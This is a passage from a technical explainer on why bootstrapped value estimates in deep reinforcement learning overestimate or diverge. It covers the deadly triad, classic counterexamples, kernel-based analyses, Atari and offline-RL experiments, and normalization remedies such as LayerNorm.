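This limit depends on how strongly the network generalizes. If the estimate for the next screen is always 90% of the current one, the limit falls to about 9. If it is always 2% higher, the estimates grow without limit, as with the faulty critic from the first section. Chen and colleagues derive r/(1 − γ) for a single step that the agent replays over and over. In normal training, other experience can break the loop. For example, if the agent has also moved left on the second screen and received nothing, training on that step pulls the value back down, but a fixed dataset may not contain such a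 step.

Their evidence comes from Alien, an Atari game in which the player moves through a maze. In each training batch of 32 steps, they counted how often the critic's highest-rated next action matched the action just taken. With 18 actions, random choice would give about 1.8 matches per batch, and the count stayed well above the number expected if the two actions were unrelated.

This is weak evidence for the loop. A player moving down a corridor should often repeat the same action, so a correct critic would also produce many matches. The count also combines steps with and without rewards, although the loop should arise only when there is a reward.

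A second experiment tested the loop more directly. For steps with a positive reward, Chen and colleagues prevented the target from using the action just taken. They compared agents with and without this rule on four games, using only 100,000 steps of play per game and several updates per step. The rule clearly improved scores on Alien. It made less difference on Amidar, Bank Heist and Breakout, where in some cases the agent did as well or slightly better without it. The researchers suggest that the loop does more harm in Alien because rewards are frequent there, and that in games with rarer rewards the loop may help by strengthening a weak learning signal.

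One clear improvement in four games shows that the rule can help, but not that the loop is a common cause of overestimation. The agent used an ensemble of 16 quantile networks, so the effect may be different in an ordinary DQN. The result on Alien also has another possible explanation. When repeating an action is best, the rule forces the target to use a worse one, which lowers the values of rewarded steps whether or not there is a loop. A useful control would apply the rule to steps without rewards, where Chen and colleagues' theory predicts no loop.

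## Divergence of bootstrapped estimates: counterexamples and a test on Atari agents

Taking the maximum over noisy estimates can make a critic's values far too high, but the error stays finite unless it grows along with the estimates. Bootstrapping can cause such growth even in problems without noise, rewards or a choice of actions. Theorists have had small examples of this since the 1990s. DQN combines all the ingredients of these examples, yet it learned to play dozens of Atari games, so it was unclear how often real agents diverge.

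### Two states and one weight

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published the simplest example in 1996. State s₁ always leads to s₂, and s₂ always leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The critic has a single weight w, and it estimates the value of s₁ as w and the value of s₂ as 2w. Both estimates are exactly correct when w = 0.

Suppose w is 10, γ is 0.99 and the learning rate η is 0.1, and the agent trains on the step from s₁ to s₂. The target for s₁ is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, so the TD error is 9.8 and the update raises w to 10.98. But the value of s₂ depends on the same weight, so it rises from 20 to 21.96. The next target is about 21.7 and the TD error is about 10.8, up from 9.8.

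In general, each update to s₁ changes the weight to

w ← (1 + η(2γ − 1)) w

The factor here is 1.098, so 100 updates multiply w by about 11,500. A smaller learning rate only slows the growth, because the factor is above 1 for any positive η when γ is above 0.5.

Training on s₂ shrinks w only slightly. The target for s₂ is 0.99 times its own value, so each update multiplies w by 0.996, and it takes 24 of these updates to undo one update on s₁. If the agent trains on both states equally often, w still diverges when γ is above 5/6.

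Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's own version calculates the targets for both states on each sweep and sets w to the value that fits them best, instead of taking small steps. This multiplies w by 6γ/5, so the threshold for γ is again 5/6. At γ = 0.99, each sweep of the exact Bellman update for a table would shrink the largest error by 1%, but fitting the targets with one weight increases both errors by about 19% per sweep.

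### Why on-policy data help

An agent that follows the process visits s₁ once and s₂ at every later step. The many small corrections from s₂ outweigh the one increase from s₁, and w goes to 0. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved a general version of this in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* for linear critics, whose predictions are weighted sums of fixed features. With a suitably decaying learning rate, TD learning converges if the agent trains on states as often as its policy visits them. For any other set of frequencies, it diverges on some problem with some choice of features.

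In the two-state example with γ = 0.99, w diverges once s₁ supplies more than about 4% of the data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through a case where s₁ supplies 99% and describes 0 as a repelling equilibrium, meaning that w stays at 0 if it starts there but otherwise moves away from 0.

A time limit can be enough to make w diverge. Suppose a simulator stops every episode after 20 steps and restarts the agent in s₁, and the code bootstraps at the time limit, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for tasks that would otherwise continue. The agent then makes 19 updates to s₂ for each update to s₁, and w grows by about 1.7% per episode. If the task really ended after 20 steps, the last target would be 0, and that update alone would multiply w by 0.6, so w would shrink over each episode.

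Convergence doesn't guarantee accuracy. For one-step bootstrapping, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove only that the final error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow, a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's guarantee also depends on the critic being linear. They constructed a nonlinear critic with three states and one weight that diverges even with on-policy data. As the weight grows, the three estimates trace out a widening spiral. The Bellman targets are closer to zero than the current estimates, but the point on the spiral nearest to those targets is farther out. They called this critic somewhat contrived and left open whether an ordinary neural network could behave the same way.

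For linear critics, removing any one part of the deadly triad prevents this kind of divergence. Without function approximation, updating s₁ would not change s₂. Without bootstrapping, the target for s₁ would be the return the agent actually collected, which is 0. With on-policy data, the corrections from s₂ would arrive often enough to prevent divergence. But each part has practical advantages, so many deep RL agents keep all three.

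### What a target network changes

A target network prevents an update from immediately changing its own target. In the two-state example, let w′ be the delayed copy of the weight. Training on s₁ now moves w towards 1.98w′, where it stops. Once the code copies w into w′, the target nearly doubles and w starts growing again.

If the code copies w to the target network every 100 updates, w takes about 2,000 updates to grow a millionfold, compared with 148 without a target network. Van Hasselt and colleagues also note in their study of the deadly triad that periodic copying slows the divergence in this example but does not stop it. With a long copying period and equal training on both states, the algorithm is almost the same as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's original version, because it fits the weight fully to one set of targets before calculating the next.

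The delay can still be useful in practice, because an agent collecting new data may reach the states it has neglected before its estimates have grown much.

### Baird's example

Value estimates can diverge even when the critic is less limited than in the two-state example. In an example that Baird published in 1995, the critic has eight weights for seven states and can give each state any value independently of the others. All rewards are again 0. The value of each of the first six states is 2wᵢ + w₈, with a separate wᵢ for each state, and the value of the seventh is w₇ + 2w₈. The critic evaluates a policy that always moves to the seventh state, but the data cover all seven states equally.

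Let γ be 0.99, w₇ be 10 and the other weights be 1. The first six states then have estimated values of 3 and the seventh has 12, so the target for every state is 11.88. The first six states each have a TD error of 8.88, and together they push the shared weight w₈ up with a strength of about 53, while the seventh state pulls it down with only 0.24. Because w₈ counts double in the seventh state's value, raising it raises all the targets.

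The weights diverge at any positive learning rate, even with exact expected updates, which have no sampling noise. Training on states as often as the evaluated policy visits them would prevent the divergence. Refitting all the weights exactly on every sweep would also prevent it, because this critic can represent any table of state values, but that remedy does not work in the two-state example.

### When the agent chooses its own data

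Both examples fix in advance how often the critic trains on each state. A Q-learning agent usually gathers its own data with a policy based on its current estimates, which may make the data more suitable for training the critic. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) builds on a 2024 proof by Meyn to show that the weights of a linear critic then stay bounded under a particular exploration policy, with no change to the Q-learning update. The agent sometimes acts uniformly at random and otherwise favors actions with higher Q-values. This preference depends on the Q-values relative to the size of the weights, so the agent doesn't become completely greedy when the weights are large.

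*Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds further convergence results and conjectures that other policies with the same scaling would also work. These results are an advance because linear Q-learning was long thought to be at risk of diverging. They don't contradict the older examples, which use data that the agent's current policy would not produce. They still allow large errors, since a bounded region can extend far beyond the true values. They also apply to linear critics, not deep networks.

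### How generalization breaks the contraction

In a deep network, the features change during training, so there is no fixed 2w to examine. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, instead ask what a single small update does to all the Q-values at once. To a first approximation,

new Q = Q + η K D (TQ − Q)

Here Q lists the Q-values of all state-action pairs, and TQ lists their Bellman targets. D contains each pair's share of the training data. K, the neural tangent kernel, describes generalization. Its entry K_ij, the dot product of the gradients for pairs i and j, measures how much training on pair j changes the estimate for pair i. K comes from function approximation, D from off-policy data and TQ from bootstrapping, so each part of the deadly triad has its own term.

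For linear critics the formula is exact. In the two-state example, training on s₁ with a TD error of δ raises the value of s₁ by ηδ and the value of s₂ by 2ηδ. The target for s₁ then rises by 1.98ηδ, which is more than the estimate rises, so the error grows. When the agent repeatedly replays a single step, the error grows whenever an update raises the discounted value of the next state by more than it raises the value of the current one.

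If training on one pair had no effect on the others, the update would be a contraction, as in a table, provided that every pair appeared in the data and the learning rate was not too high. Achiam and colleagues prove that the linear update remains a contraction if generalization is weak enough. For every pair i, they require η K_ii ρ_i < 1 and

(1 + γ) × Σ |K_ij| ρ_j ≤ (1 − γ) × K_ii ρ_i

where ρ_i is the share of the data from pair i and the sum covers all the other pairs. At γ = 0.99, the combined influence of all other pairs can be at most 0.5% of the pair's influence on itself. With 1,000 equally common pairs, this allows each of the others an average of only 0.0005%.

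Achiam and colleagues call this condition extremely restrictive and say that ordinary networks are unlikely to produce contractions. But an update that fails the condition can still converge. For example, the two-state critic fails it even with on-policy data, where w converges. The analysis is therefore more useful for explaining divergence than for predicting it in a particular agent.

It also helps explain why missing data are dangerous. In a table, a pair that never appears in the data keeps its initial value. Bootstrapping will spread any error in that value, but the error cannot grow. In a network, training on other pairs also changes the missing pair's value. If that value rises, the targets of the pairs that lead there rise too, and training on those targets can push the missing pair's value up again.

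The learning rate can cause two other failures. The update can overshoot its targets, or the weights can move so far that the first-order formula no longer holds.

### Removing the unwanted generalization

Achiam and colleagues measured K in newly initialized networks, using 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robots. Deeper networks generalized more strongly between pairs, while width had no clear effect. Networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, usually generalized more than those with tanh or sine units.

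They then designed an algorithm, PreQN, to cancel this generalization. For each training batch, PreQN calculates K and adjusts the TD errors so that every estimate in the batch moves towards its own target. It then shrinks the step until the actual changes in the Q-values closely match the intended ones. PreQN uses plain gradient steps and a single critic, without a target network.

On five simulated robot tasks with seven seeds each, PreQN with sine units was stable and roughly competitive with TD3 and soft actor-critic. It did better on Swimmer and Ant, for example, and worse on Hopper. PreQN was stable without most of the usual safeguards, which supports the idea that generalization drives much of the instability. It was more than 50% slower than soft actor-critic.

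With ReLU units, PreQN still diverged occasionally. Lowering the learning rate fixed this but noticeably reduced performance. One likely reason for the divergence is that PreQN cancels generalization only within a batch, while the next states used to compute the targets are often outside it.

Less generalization isn't always better, either. Switching TD3 from ReLU to sine units made its updates match their targets more closely but generally worsened its performance. The researchers hadn't retuned TD3 for sine units, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Still, an agent needs some generalization to act sensibly in states it has never seen.

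### A test with 57,456 training runs

The 2018 study by van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often variants of DQN diverge in practice. They varied each part of the triad separately:

- To change the amount of bootstrapping, they added up the rewards from 1, 3 or 10 steps before using an estimate.
- To change the function approximation, they used four network sizes.
- To make the data more or less off-policy, they used prioritized replay, which trains more often on steps with large TD errors. The probability of choosing a step is proportional to its error raised to a power of 0, ½, 1 or 2, where 0 means uniform sampling. They tested the non-zero powers with and without a correction that gives frequently sampled steps less weight.

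They also compared four ways of calculating the target, giving 336 settings. Each setting ran three times on each of 57 games, for 57,456 runs. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so they counted an estimate above 100 in absolute value as soft divergence.

No run produced a NaN, the "not a number" result that a program returns when its arithmetic breaks down. Van Hasselt and colleagues conclude that unbounded divergence is uncommon in this kind of agent. Soft divergence was common, though, and it depended heavily on the target:

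| Target | Network that picks the next action | Network that evaluates it | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Current | Current | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Delayed copy | Current | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | Delayed copy | Delayed copy | Below 33% |
| Double Q-learning | Current | Delayed copy | About 10% |

The inverse version is included only to separate the effect of overestimation from the effect of immediate feedback. Like Double Q-learning, it reduces overestimation, but it takes the value from the network in training, so each update can immediately change its own target. It had about half as much soft divergence as Q-learning, so overestimation accounts for a large part of the problem. The two versions that evaluated actions with the delayed copy were the most stable, which suggests that slowing the feedback also helps a lot, even though it can't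 prevent divergence in the two-state example.

The other changes had these effects:

| Change | Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| From 1-step to 10-step returns | 94% → 21% | Also fell |
| From small to larger networks | 53% → 67% | About 10% throughout |
| From uniform replay to strong prioritization | 52% → 77% | 2% → 23% |

Longer returns had the largest effect. The overall rate of 61% for Q-learning implies about 68% for 3-step returns, so most of the improvement came between 3 and 10 steps. In the two-state example, 10-step returns would not prevent divergence. If the agent trained only on s₁, the target would be 2γⁿw, and w would grow without bound for any n below 69. The network probably generalizes less between Atari screens ten steps apart because they look different, whereas the values of s₁ and s₂ always depend on the same weight.

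Van Hasselt and colleagues expected a large network to behave more like a table and diverge less, and were surprised when larger networks did not diverge less. Measurements by Achiam and colleagues suggest why. The Atari networks differed in width, not depth, and Achiam and colleagues found no clear link between width and generalization. But wider networks had larger diagonal entries in K, so each update changes the estimates more. These measurements came from untrained networks for robot tasks, so they offer only a possible explanation.

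Prioritization made even Double Q-learning much less stable, which is the clearest evidence that off-policy data matter. Soft divergence was up to 10% more common without the correction for frequently sampled steps. Neither a target network nor a correction for overestimation fully removes the effect of an unbalanced data distribution.

### Soft divergence and scores

Settings with unrealistic Q-values usually had low scores. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the median human-normalized score of each setting with its median largest Q-value. Many settings with one-step returns had low scores and very high Q-values, while 10-step returns tended to give better scores and fewer unrealistic values. Heavy prioritization lowered scores and made unrealistic values more common.

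This doesn't prove that inflated values caused the low scores. Ten-step returns also carry reward information back to earlier states faster, so they could improve an agent's play even if its values were never inflated. Larger networks scored better despite more soft divergence under Q-learning. Some Q-learning agents played reasonably well with values of around 1,000, presumably because they still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

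The best setting in the study used 10-step returns, uniform replay, a large network and ordinary Q-learning, the least stable of the four targets. An agent with longer returns and uniform replay could apparently do well without a target network, at least in fairly short runs.

### Why very large estimates came back

Value estimates often rose above a million early in training and then fell below 100. This is impossible in the original two-state example, where the same factor multiplies w at every update. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced the pattern by giving the critic a second weight, u:

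value of s₁ = w(1 + u), value of s₂ = w(2 + u)

With u fixed at 0, this is the original critic. If the agent trains both weights on both states equally often, the values grow at first and then return to 0.

This happens because u makes the two states more alike. When u is 0, the value of s₂ is twice that of s₁, but when u is 48, it is only about 2% higher. At first, the TD errors increase both weights, and u rises faster as w grows. Once the two values are close, the target for s₁ is barely above its estimate, and the corrections from s₂ become strong enough to bring w back down.

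For very small learning rates and γ = 0.99, one can calculate the whole path. If w starts at 1 and u at 0, w grows to about 47 and then falls. The value of s₂ peaks at about 2,300, and both values then shrink to 0 while u settles near 48. The growth ends because it changes the features, which cannot happen in a critic with fixed features.

The result is different if the agent trains only on s₁. The second weight still stops the growth, but no updates from s₂ correct the values. With the same starting point, the value of s₁ settles at 9,801 and the value of s₂ at 9,900. Since 0.99 × 9,900 is 9,801, the TD error for s₁ is 0 and learning stops, although both true values are 0. A flexible critic can therefore avoid unbounded growth and still learn badly wrong values, with no sign of the error in its training loss.

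Many weights in a deep network could play the role of u, and an Atari agent keeps collecting data from the states it overvalues. Together, these could plausibly explain the recoveries. The study shows that the two patterns look alike, but it doesn't identify which weights changed in the Atari networks or test whether the new data were necessary.

### How far the Atari result extends

The absence of NaNs is only weak evidence against divergence. A 32-bit number overflows only at around 10³⁸, so an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a billion billion without producing a NaN. The agents also used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001, which limited each weight's movement to little more than 120 over the roughly 1.2 million updates in a run. The Q-values could still become enormous, but with only four layers of weights, they were unlikely to overflow during a run.

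Each run lasted about 20 million frames, or 5 million decisions. Van Hasselt and colleagues say this is too short for the best possible scores but long enough to study how learning behaves. The runs cover the early period when the estimates rose and fell, but not instability that might appear much later. The networks were small by current standards, and the largest had two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 512 units.

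Clipped rewards and a fixed γ made impossible values easy to recognize, but because of them the experiment provides no evidence about agents with very large rewards or longer horizons. The study also summarizes soft divergence across all 57 games, so it could have been frequent in a few games even if the overall rate was low.

Later studies support parts of the result without repeating the full experiment. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) reports divergence in only 0.9% of its experiments. It also reports that function approximation caused little error when the network had enough capacity. This second finding is compatible with the higher rate of soft divergence in large Atari networks, because a network can have enough capacity to represent the right values and still be unstable while learning them.

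*Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) examined the role of missing data more directly, in a small task where an agent moves around a plane. It used different random seeds to train critics on a fixed set of steps, then measured how much their Q-values disagreed. Estimates were almost perfect for steps that ended the episode, since their targets contain no estimates. The critics disagreed more when a step led to a state with no recorded next action, because its target then relied on a value that training had never directly updated. These results can't be compared with the Atari percentages, which are based on Q-values above 100 rather than disagreement between seeds.

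The Atari agents also reused their data lightly. They made one update for every four decisions, with 32 steps in each batch, so each recorded step was used about eight times on average. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, soft actor-critic made 32 updates per decision on a humanoid running task, 128 times as many. Its Q-values diverged even on the agent's own training data, where the critic should have been most accurate. This happened at seemingly arbitrary points in training, not just near the start.

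## Divergence when data are fixed or heavily reused

The Atari agents in the 2018 study kept playing while they learned, and they used each recorded step only about eight times. When such an agent overvalues an action, it usually tries the action, and the worse-than-predicted result is added to its training data. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset never gets this correction, and one that makes many updates per step of play may get it too late.

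### Actions missing from the data

In offline RL, an agent trains entirely on recorded steps and cannot act until training is over. This is attractive in fields such as healthcare, where experimenting with a half-trained policy could hurt someone. But the Q-learning target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), depends on the best action in the next state, and the data may contain no example of that action there.

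Suppose a robot's motor accepts torques from −1 to 1, but all the torques recorded near a certain state lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Those actions have a value of 10. The critic has no data on a torque of 1 and happens to estimate its value at 50. The target for the previous step uses the highest estimate, so with no reward and γ = 0.99, it is 49.5 instead of 9.9. A robot that was still collecting data would apply full torque, fall over and learn that the estimate was wrong. In offline RL, this error, called extrapolation error, stays and spreads to earlier states.

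Extrapolation error resembles the overestimation from taking a maximum over noisy estimates. However, recording more steps with the same policy does little to reduce extrapolation error, because the new steps cover the same narrow range of torques.

When a neural network estimates the values, training on the recorded torques also changes the estimate for the unrecorded one, so that wrong value can grow, as with the missing pairs in the previous section.

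### When an update raises its own target

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, by Yue, Lu and colleagues, calls this growth self-excitation. Take one recorded state and action, x, and let x\* be the next state together with the action that the critic rates highest there. As in the two-state example, the TD error grows if training on x raises the target by more than the estimate. In terms of the neural tangent kernel k from the previous section, this happens when

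γ k(x\*, x) > k(x, x)

A dataset contains many steps that affect each other, so the full test uses a matrix:

A = γ G(X\*, X) − G(X, X)

X lists all the recorded state-action pairs and X\* lists the corresponding next pairs. Each entry of G measures how much training on one pair changes the estimate for another. One small update with learning rate η turns the list of TD errors u into

u ← (I + ηA) u

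An eigenvector of A is a pattern of errors that this update multiplies by 1 + ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is negative, the pattern shrinks. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, its pattern grows with every update and eventually dominates the rest. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM. Its sign is meant to separate stable critics from diverging ones, whereas a stable critic can fail the stricter contraction condition of Achiam and colleagues.

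This works only if A stays roughly constant, but the network's features and preferred actions normally both change during training. Yue and colleagues assume that the preferred actions eventually stop changing and that the kernel then keeps a fixed direction, although it may grow in size. They observed both in their experiments on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated robots, but could not fully explain why. The analysis also assumes a vanishingly small learning rate, no slowly updated target network and no constraint on the policy. It does not cover agents that keep collecting data, because the new data disturb the kernel.

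When values diverged, the preferred actions moved to the edge of the allowed range. A network with ReLU units is nearly linear far from its training data, so small changes in the weights can greatly change its predictions at distant points. In a demonstration with a two-layer network, raising the prediction at (0.1, 0.2) raised the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. Each update therefore raises the values of extreme actions the most, so they remain the highest-rated actions and continue to raise the targets.

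### Forecasts compared with real runs

Yue and colleagues trained offline critics with different discount factors. SEEM was positive in the runs whose estimates later exceeded a million, and larger discount factors gave a larger SEEM, as the formula implies. Within a run, SEEM and the value estimates rose at about the same time, so it is less clear how much advance warning the measure gives.

The theory also predicts how fast the estimates grow. If every weight in an L-layer ReLU network doubles and the biases are negligible, the output grows by a factor of 2^L and the kernel by a factor of 2^(2L − 2). Larger weights therefore increase both the estimates and the amount each update changes them. For a linear critic (L = 1), the kernel stays the same and growth is exponential. With two layers and plain gradient descent, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the errors, so the errors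 reach infinity after a finite number of updates. Until then, the inverse of their size falls linearly towards zero.

To test this, Yue and colleagues used a small task in which an agent moves around a plane and every reward is 0, with a dataset of 100 state-action pairs. They fitted a line to the inverse error between steps 450 and 500. The line reached zero at step 605, and when they continued training, the estimates and weights became NaN at that step. On the fitted line, the total size of the errors was 4.5 at step 450, 6.6 at step 500 and about 140 at step 600.

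The forecast is impressive, but it applies only to a divergence that has already begun, predicting its end about 100 updates in advance. The researchers chose a toy task because critics trained this way on D4RL diverged too quickly to measure.

Adam slows the growth. Once the gradients keep pointing in the same direction, Adam moves each weight by a nearly constant amount per update, so the estimates of a critic with L layers grow as the number of updates to the power L. Three-layer critics trained with Adam on D4RL followed this closely, with estimates growing as the cube of the number of updates.

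Cubic growth is slow enough that the program may never crash. A critic whose value estimates reached a million after 100,000 updates would need about 7 × 10¹⁵ updates to exceed the largest 32-bit floating-point number.

### Keeping the policy or the values in check

Most offline methods try to keep unrecorded actions with high value estimates out of the target. Policy-constraint methods keep the agent's actions close to the recorded ones. TD3+BC, for example, adds a behavior cloning term to the actor's loss to penalize actions that differ from those in the data. Diffusion-QL does something similar with a diffusion model, which can represent several distinct ways of acting in the same state. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead changes the critic's loss to lower the values of unrecorded actions.

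In the torque example, a policy constraint would keep the agent from choosing a torque of 1, and CQL would push the estimate of 50 down. Both would hurt performance if full torque were the best action. The designer also has to choose the strength of the constraint or penalty, and the best setting varies between tasks.

Yue and colleagues varied the strength of the constraint in Diffusion-QL on a task where a four-legged robot has to cross a large maze. With a weight of 0.5, the agent reached a decent score, but then its values diverged and the score fell to zero. With a weight of 10, the values stayed stable, but the agent never got out of the maze because it copied the poor routes in the data. Adding LayerNorm to the critic kept the values stable at a weight of 0.5, and the agent kept its score.

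Adding LayerNorm to Diffusion-QL raised its average score at the end of training from 29.6 to 73.1 over six maze tasks, and training more often on successful routes as well raised it to 80.8. Without LayerNorm, its best score during training averaged 75.4, so it often found a good policy and then lost it. Stopping at the right moment would help, but finding that moment means testing policies in the real environment, which offline RL is supposed to avoid.

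Divergence is even harder to prevent with small datasets. The D4RL datasets contain whole trajectories, so the state that ends one recorded step usually begins the next, and training on the next step corrects that state's value. When the researchers kept only a random 1% of the steps, most of these links disappeared, and values diverged with every method they tried, including CQL and the policy-constraint methods. On these reduced datasets, LayerNorm raised CQL's total score over nine robot datasets from 50 to 300, and TD3+BC's from 70 to 228. It made little difference on the full datasets, where these methods already worked well.

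### Many updates on little data

An online agent with a high update-to-data ratio also makes many updates on fixed data between environment steps. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, by Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, examines an extreme case. A soft actor-critic agent collected 1,000 random steps on a simple task in which a simulated finger spins an object. It then made between 25,000 and 100,000 updates on those steps alone before continuing normal training.

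Nikishin and colleagues had earlier found that agents never recovered from this treatment, called priming, and blamed overfitting to early experience. Hussing and colleagues found that many agents did recover, although longer priming delayed recovery more. They also argue against the overfitting explanation, because a critic that had overfitted the 1,000 steps would have accurate values for them, but the primed critics gave hugely inflated values even to those steps.

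Unseen actions seem to start the inflation in value estimates. When the researchers added a behavior cloning term during priming, the values diverged much less, though they still rose. Soft actor-critic already takes the lower of two critics' estimates, but this did not prevent the divergence either. Dropout and weight decay helped somewhat, but they need tuning for each task.

The choice of optimizer also affects divergence. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, called momentum, and a running average of the squared gradient, which it uses to scale each step. Replacing Adam with gradient descent plus ordinary momentum during priming removed almost all of the divergence. RMSProp, which keeps only the scaling, made it worse. The scaling therefore seems to contribute more to the divergence than the momentum does.

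This seems to conflict with Yue and colleagues' finding that plain gradient descent blows up faster than Adam. One possible explanation is that Adam takes steps of a similar size even when gradients are tiny, so it quickly reaches the point where self-excitation begins. Gradient descent may only have postponed divergence beyond 100,000 updates. Hussing and colleagues note that values can converge extremely slowly without an optimizer like Adam, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Their optimizer test also used a smoother activation function than ReLU. With ReLU, gradient descent made the actor diverge instead.

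Their solution was the feature normalization mentioned earlier, which divides the features that enter the last layer by their length:

f(x) = x / ‖x‖

All feature vectors then have length 1, so the last layer alone sets the scale of the values. After 100,000 priming updates, this agent's value estimates were about a tenth of its total reward per episode. One would expect this ratio with episodes of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, because a constant reward r has a discounted sum of about 100r and a total of 1,000r.

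Hussing and colleagues then tested the change in normal training on 15 simulated control tasks. The usual remedy at high update ratios is to reset the networks periodically and retrain them from the replay buffer. With 8 updates per step and no resets, the normalized agent scored about the same on average as the standard agent with 32 updates and resets. Its score dropped slightly at 32 updates, and resetting only the actor reversed much of that drop, so the critic was not the only problem.

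The difference was larger on tasks with a simulated dog, whose body is complicated to control. Soft actor-critic with resets did no better than random play on these tasks, but the normalized agent learned all of them with one update per step. Diverging values can therefore prevent learning even without heavy data reuse, and the researchers saw this most often in tasks where early rewards are small and uninformative.

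### Wide critics without normalization

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, measured how often critics diverge and whether one can tell in advance. Most of their 612 runs used soft actor-critic, and the rest used TD3. Nearly all the critics were 2,048 units wide, eight times the usual width, with no normalization. This was a deliberate stress test. As described earlier, their script stopped a run when the loss exceeded 10⁸ or the average size of the Q-values exceeded 10⁶. With soft actor-critic and 4 updates per step, the results over 80,000 steps were:

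| Task | Runs | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 64 | 31 |
| Ant | 32 | 11 |
| Hopper | 16 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 0 |
| Humanoid | 12 | 0 |

Whether the same settings work can depend on the robot. At 16 updates per step, the script stopped all 14 runs on Walker2d and all 11 on Ant, but none of the 32 on HalfCheetah.

The 64 Walker2d runs differed only in their random seeds. To predict which would fail, the researchers measured how fast the logarithm of the average Q-value rose between steps 5,000 and 15,000. In a pair of runs, the one with faster early growth was stopped first 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% of the time on Ant, compared with 50% for guessing. At step 15,000, the Q-values of the runs that later failed still had to grow by a typical factor of 122 on Walker2d and 389 on Ant. For TD3, early growth was no better than chance as a predictor.

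Extending the early growth as a straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts failure much too early, by a median of 32,000 steps on Walker2d. The curve bent downward in all 72 stopped runs that the researchers checked. Polynomial growth under Adam would produce this bend, but they did not test whether the growth followed a particular power.

Bu and colleagues used the signal to abandon risky runs at step 15,000, which saved 9.9% of the computing steps on Walker2d. The practical benefit is modest because setting the threshold required 64 complete runs, and the savings would offset that computation only after 584 more runs of the same configuration. The threshold also didn't transfer well, since with the one for Ant they would have abandoned 57 of the 64 Walker2d runs.

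The surviving runs also had Q-values that were far too high. On Walker2d, the 33 surviving critics ended with a median Q-value of about 100,000, while the best average return in a typical run was only about 450. Q-values were still rising in 30 of these critics, and many of the surviving runs might have failed with a few thousand more steps.

The evidence that growing Q-values are not recoverable is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the script ended each failing run and nobody saw what would have happened next. Four surviving Ant runs continued to 200,000 steps. Their Q-values peaked at between about 8,000 and 70,000, then fell to a few hundred without intervention, much like the recoveries in the Atari study. In three of the four runs, they later began to rise again.

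### Collapsed features that still learn

Large Q-values often appear alongside a loss of useful features. Many units may become dormant, outputting almost nothing for any input, and the remaining features may become so similar that they carry little separate information. Researchers measure this redundancy with the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions the features use. They often group both problems under the term plasticity loss, because the affected network may struggle to learn anything new.

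Bu and colleagues found that this collapse can occur without divergence. On HalfCheetah with 16 updates per step, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant, yet the Q-values stayed around 100 and the agent's return was still rising at 60,000 steps. On Walker2d and Ant, the number of dormant units at step 15,000 did not help predict which runs would fail.

Rank collapse did harm, since periodically resetting the HalfCheetah critic improved the return in all six pairs of runs. A further fall in rank after learning had started predicted failure about as well as early growth did, probably because the two happened at about the same time. Hussing and colleagues similarly found that, after priming, agents recovered from a moderate loss of rank but could get stuck after a severe one.

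Networks of ordinary size did much better in the one check that Bu and colleagues ran. With a width of 256, a batch size of 256 instead of 2,048, and 16 updates per step on Walker2d, the script stopped none of 24 runs in 40,000 steps. The largest average Q-value in a typical run was 349. The check changed the actor width, critic width and batch size together, so it doesn't show which of them matters. Critics 256 units wide can still diverge, as they did in the experiments of Hussing and colleagues.

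### How LayerNorm limits the feedback

For each input, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. In practice the network then applies a learned scale and shift. If an extreme action makes all the activations ten times as large, the division cancels the increase.

LayerNorm changes the kernel behind SEEM. Yue and colleagues prove that in a two-layer ReLU network, k(x, x′) grows in proportion to the distance as x′ moves away from x along the same line through the origin. With LayerNorm, it never exceeds a fixed limit. In their two-dimensional demonstration with LayerNorm, training at one point affected nearby points most and distant points less, as desired. They give an intuitive argument, not a proof, that limiting the kernel makes SEEM smaller.

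They also compared several regularization methods on a D4RL walking task, using TD3 without a slowly updated target network. LayerNorm kept SEEM low and the values stable. Normalizing the output layer's weights helped less, and weight decay and dropout made almost no difference. Batch normalization, which normalizes each unit over a batch of examples, started well but became unstable, possibly because the recorded actions and the policy's actions have different statistics.

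Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, prove a stronger result. Consider a small change to the weights of the last layer. Let a be its effect on the current estimate and b its effect on the estimate for the next state. The part of their stability condition that comes from off-policy data is the average of

γab − a²

and a positive value means that the update can push the weights away from a solution. In the two-state example, a is 1 and b is 2, which gives 0.98. For a given b, the expression is largest when a = γb/2, where it equals (γb/2)². Without normalization, b can be as large as the features of the next state allow. With LayerNorm, the features have a length of at most about 1, so for a change of size 1 the expression cannot exceed γ²/4, or 0.245 at γ = 0.99, whatever data the agent trains on.

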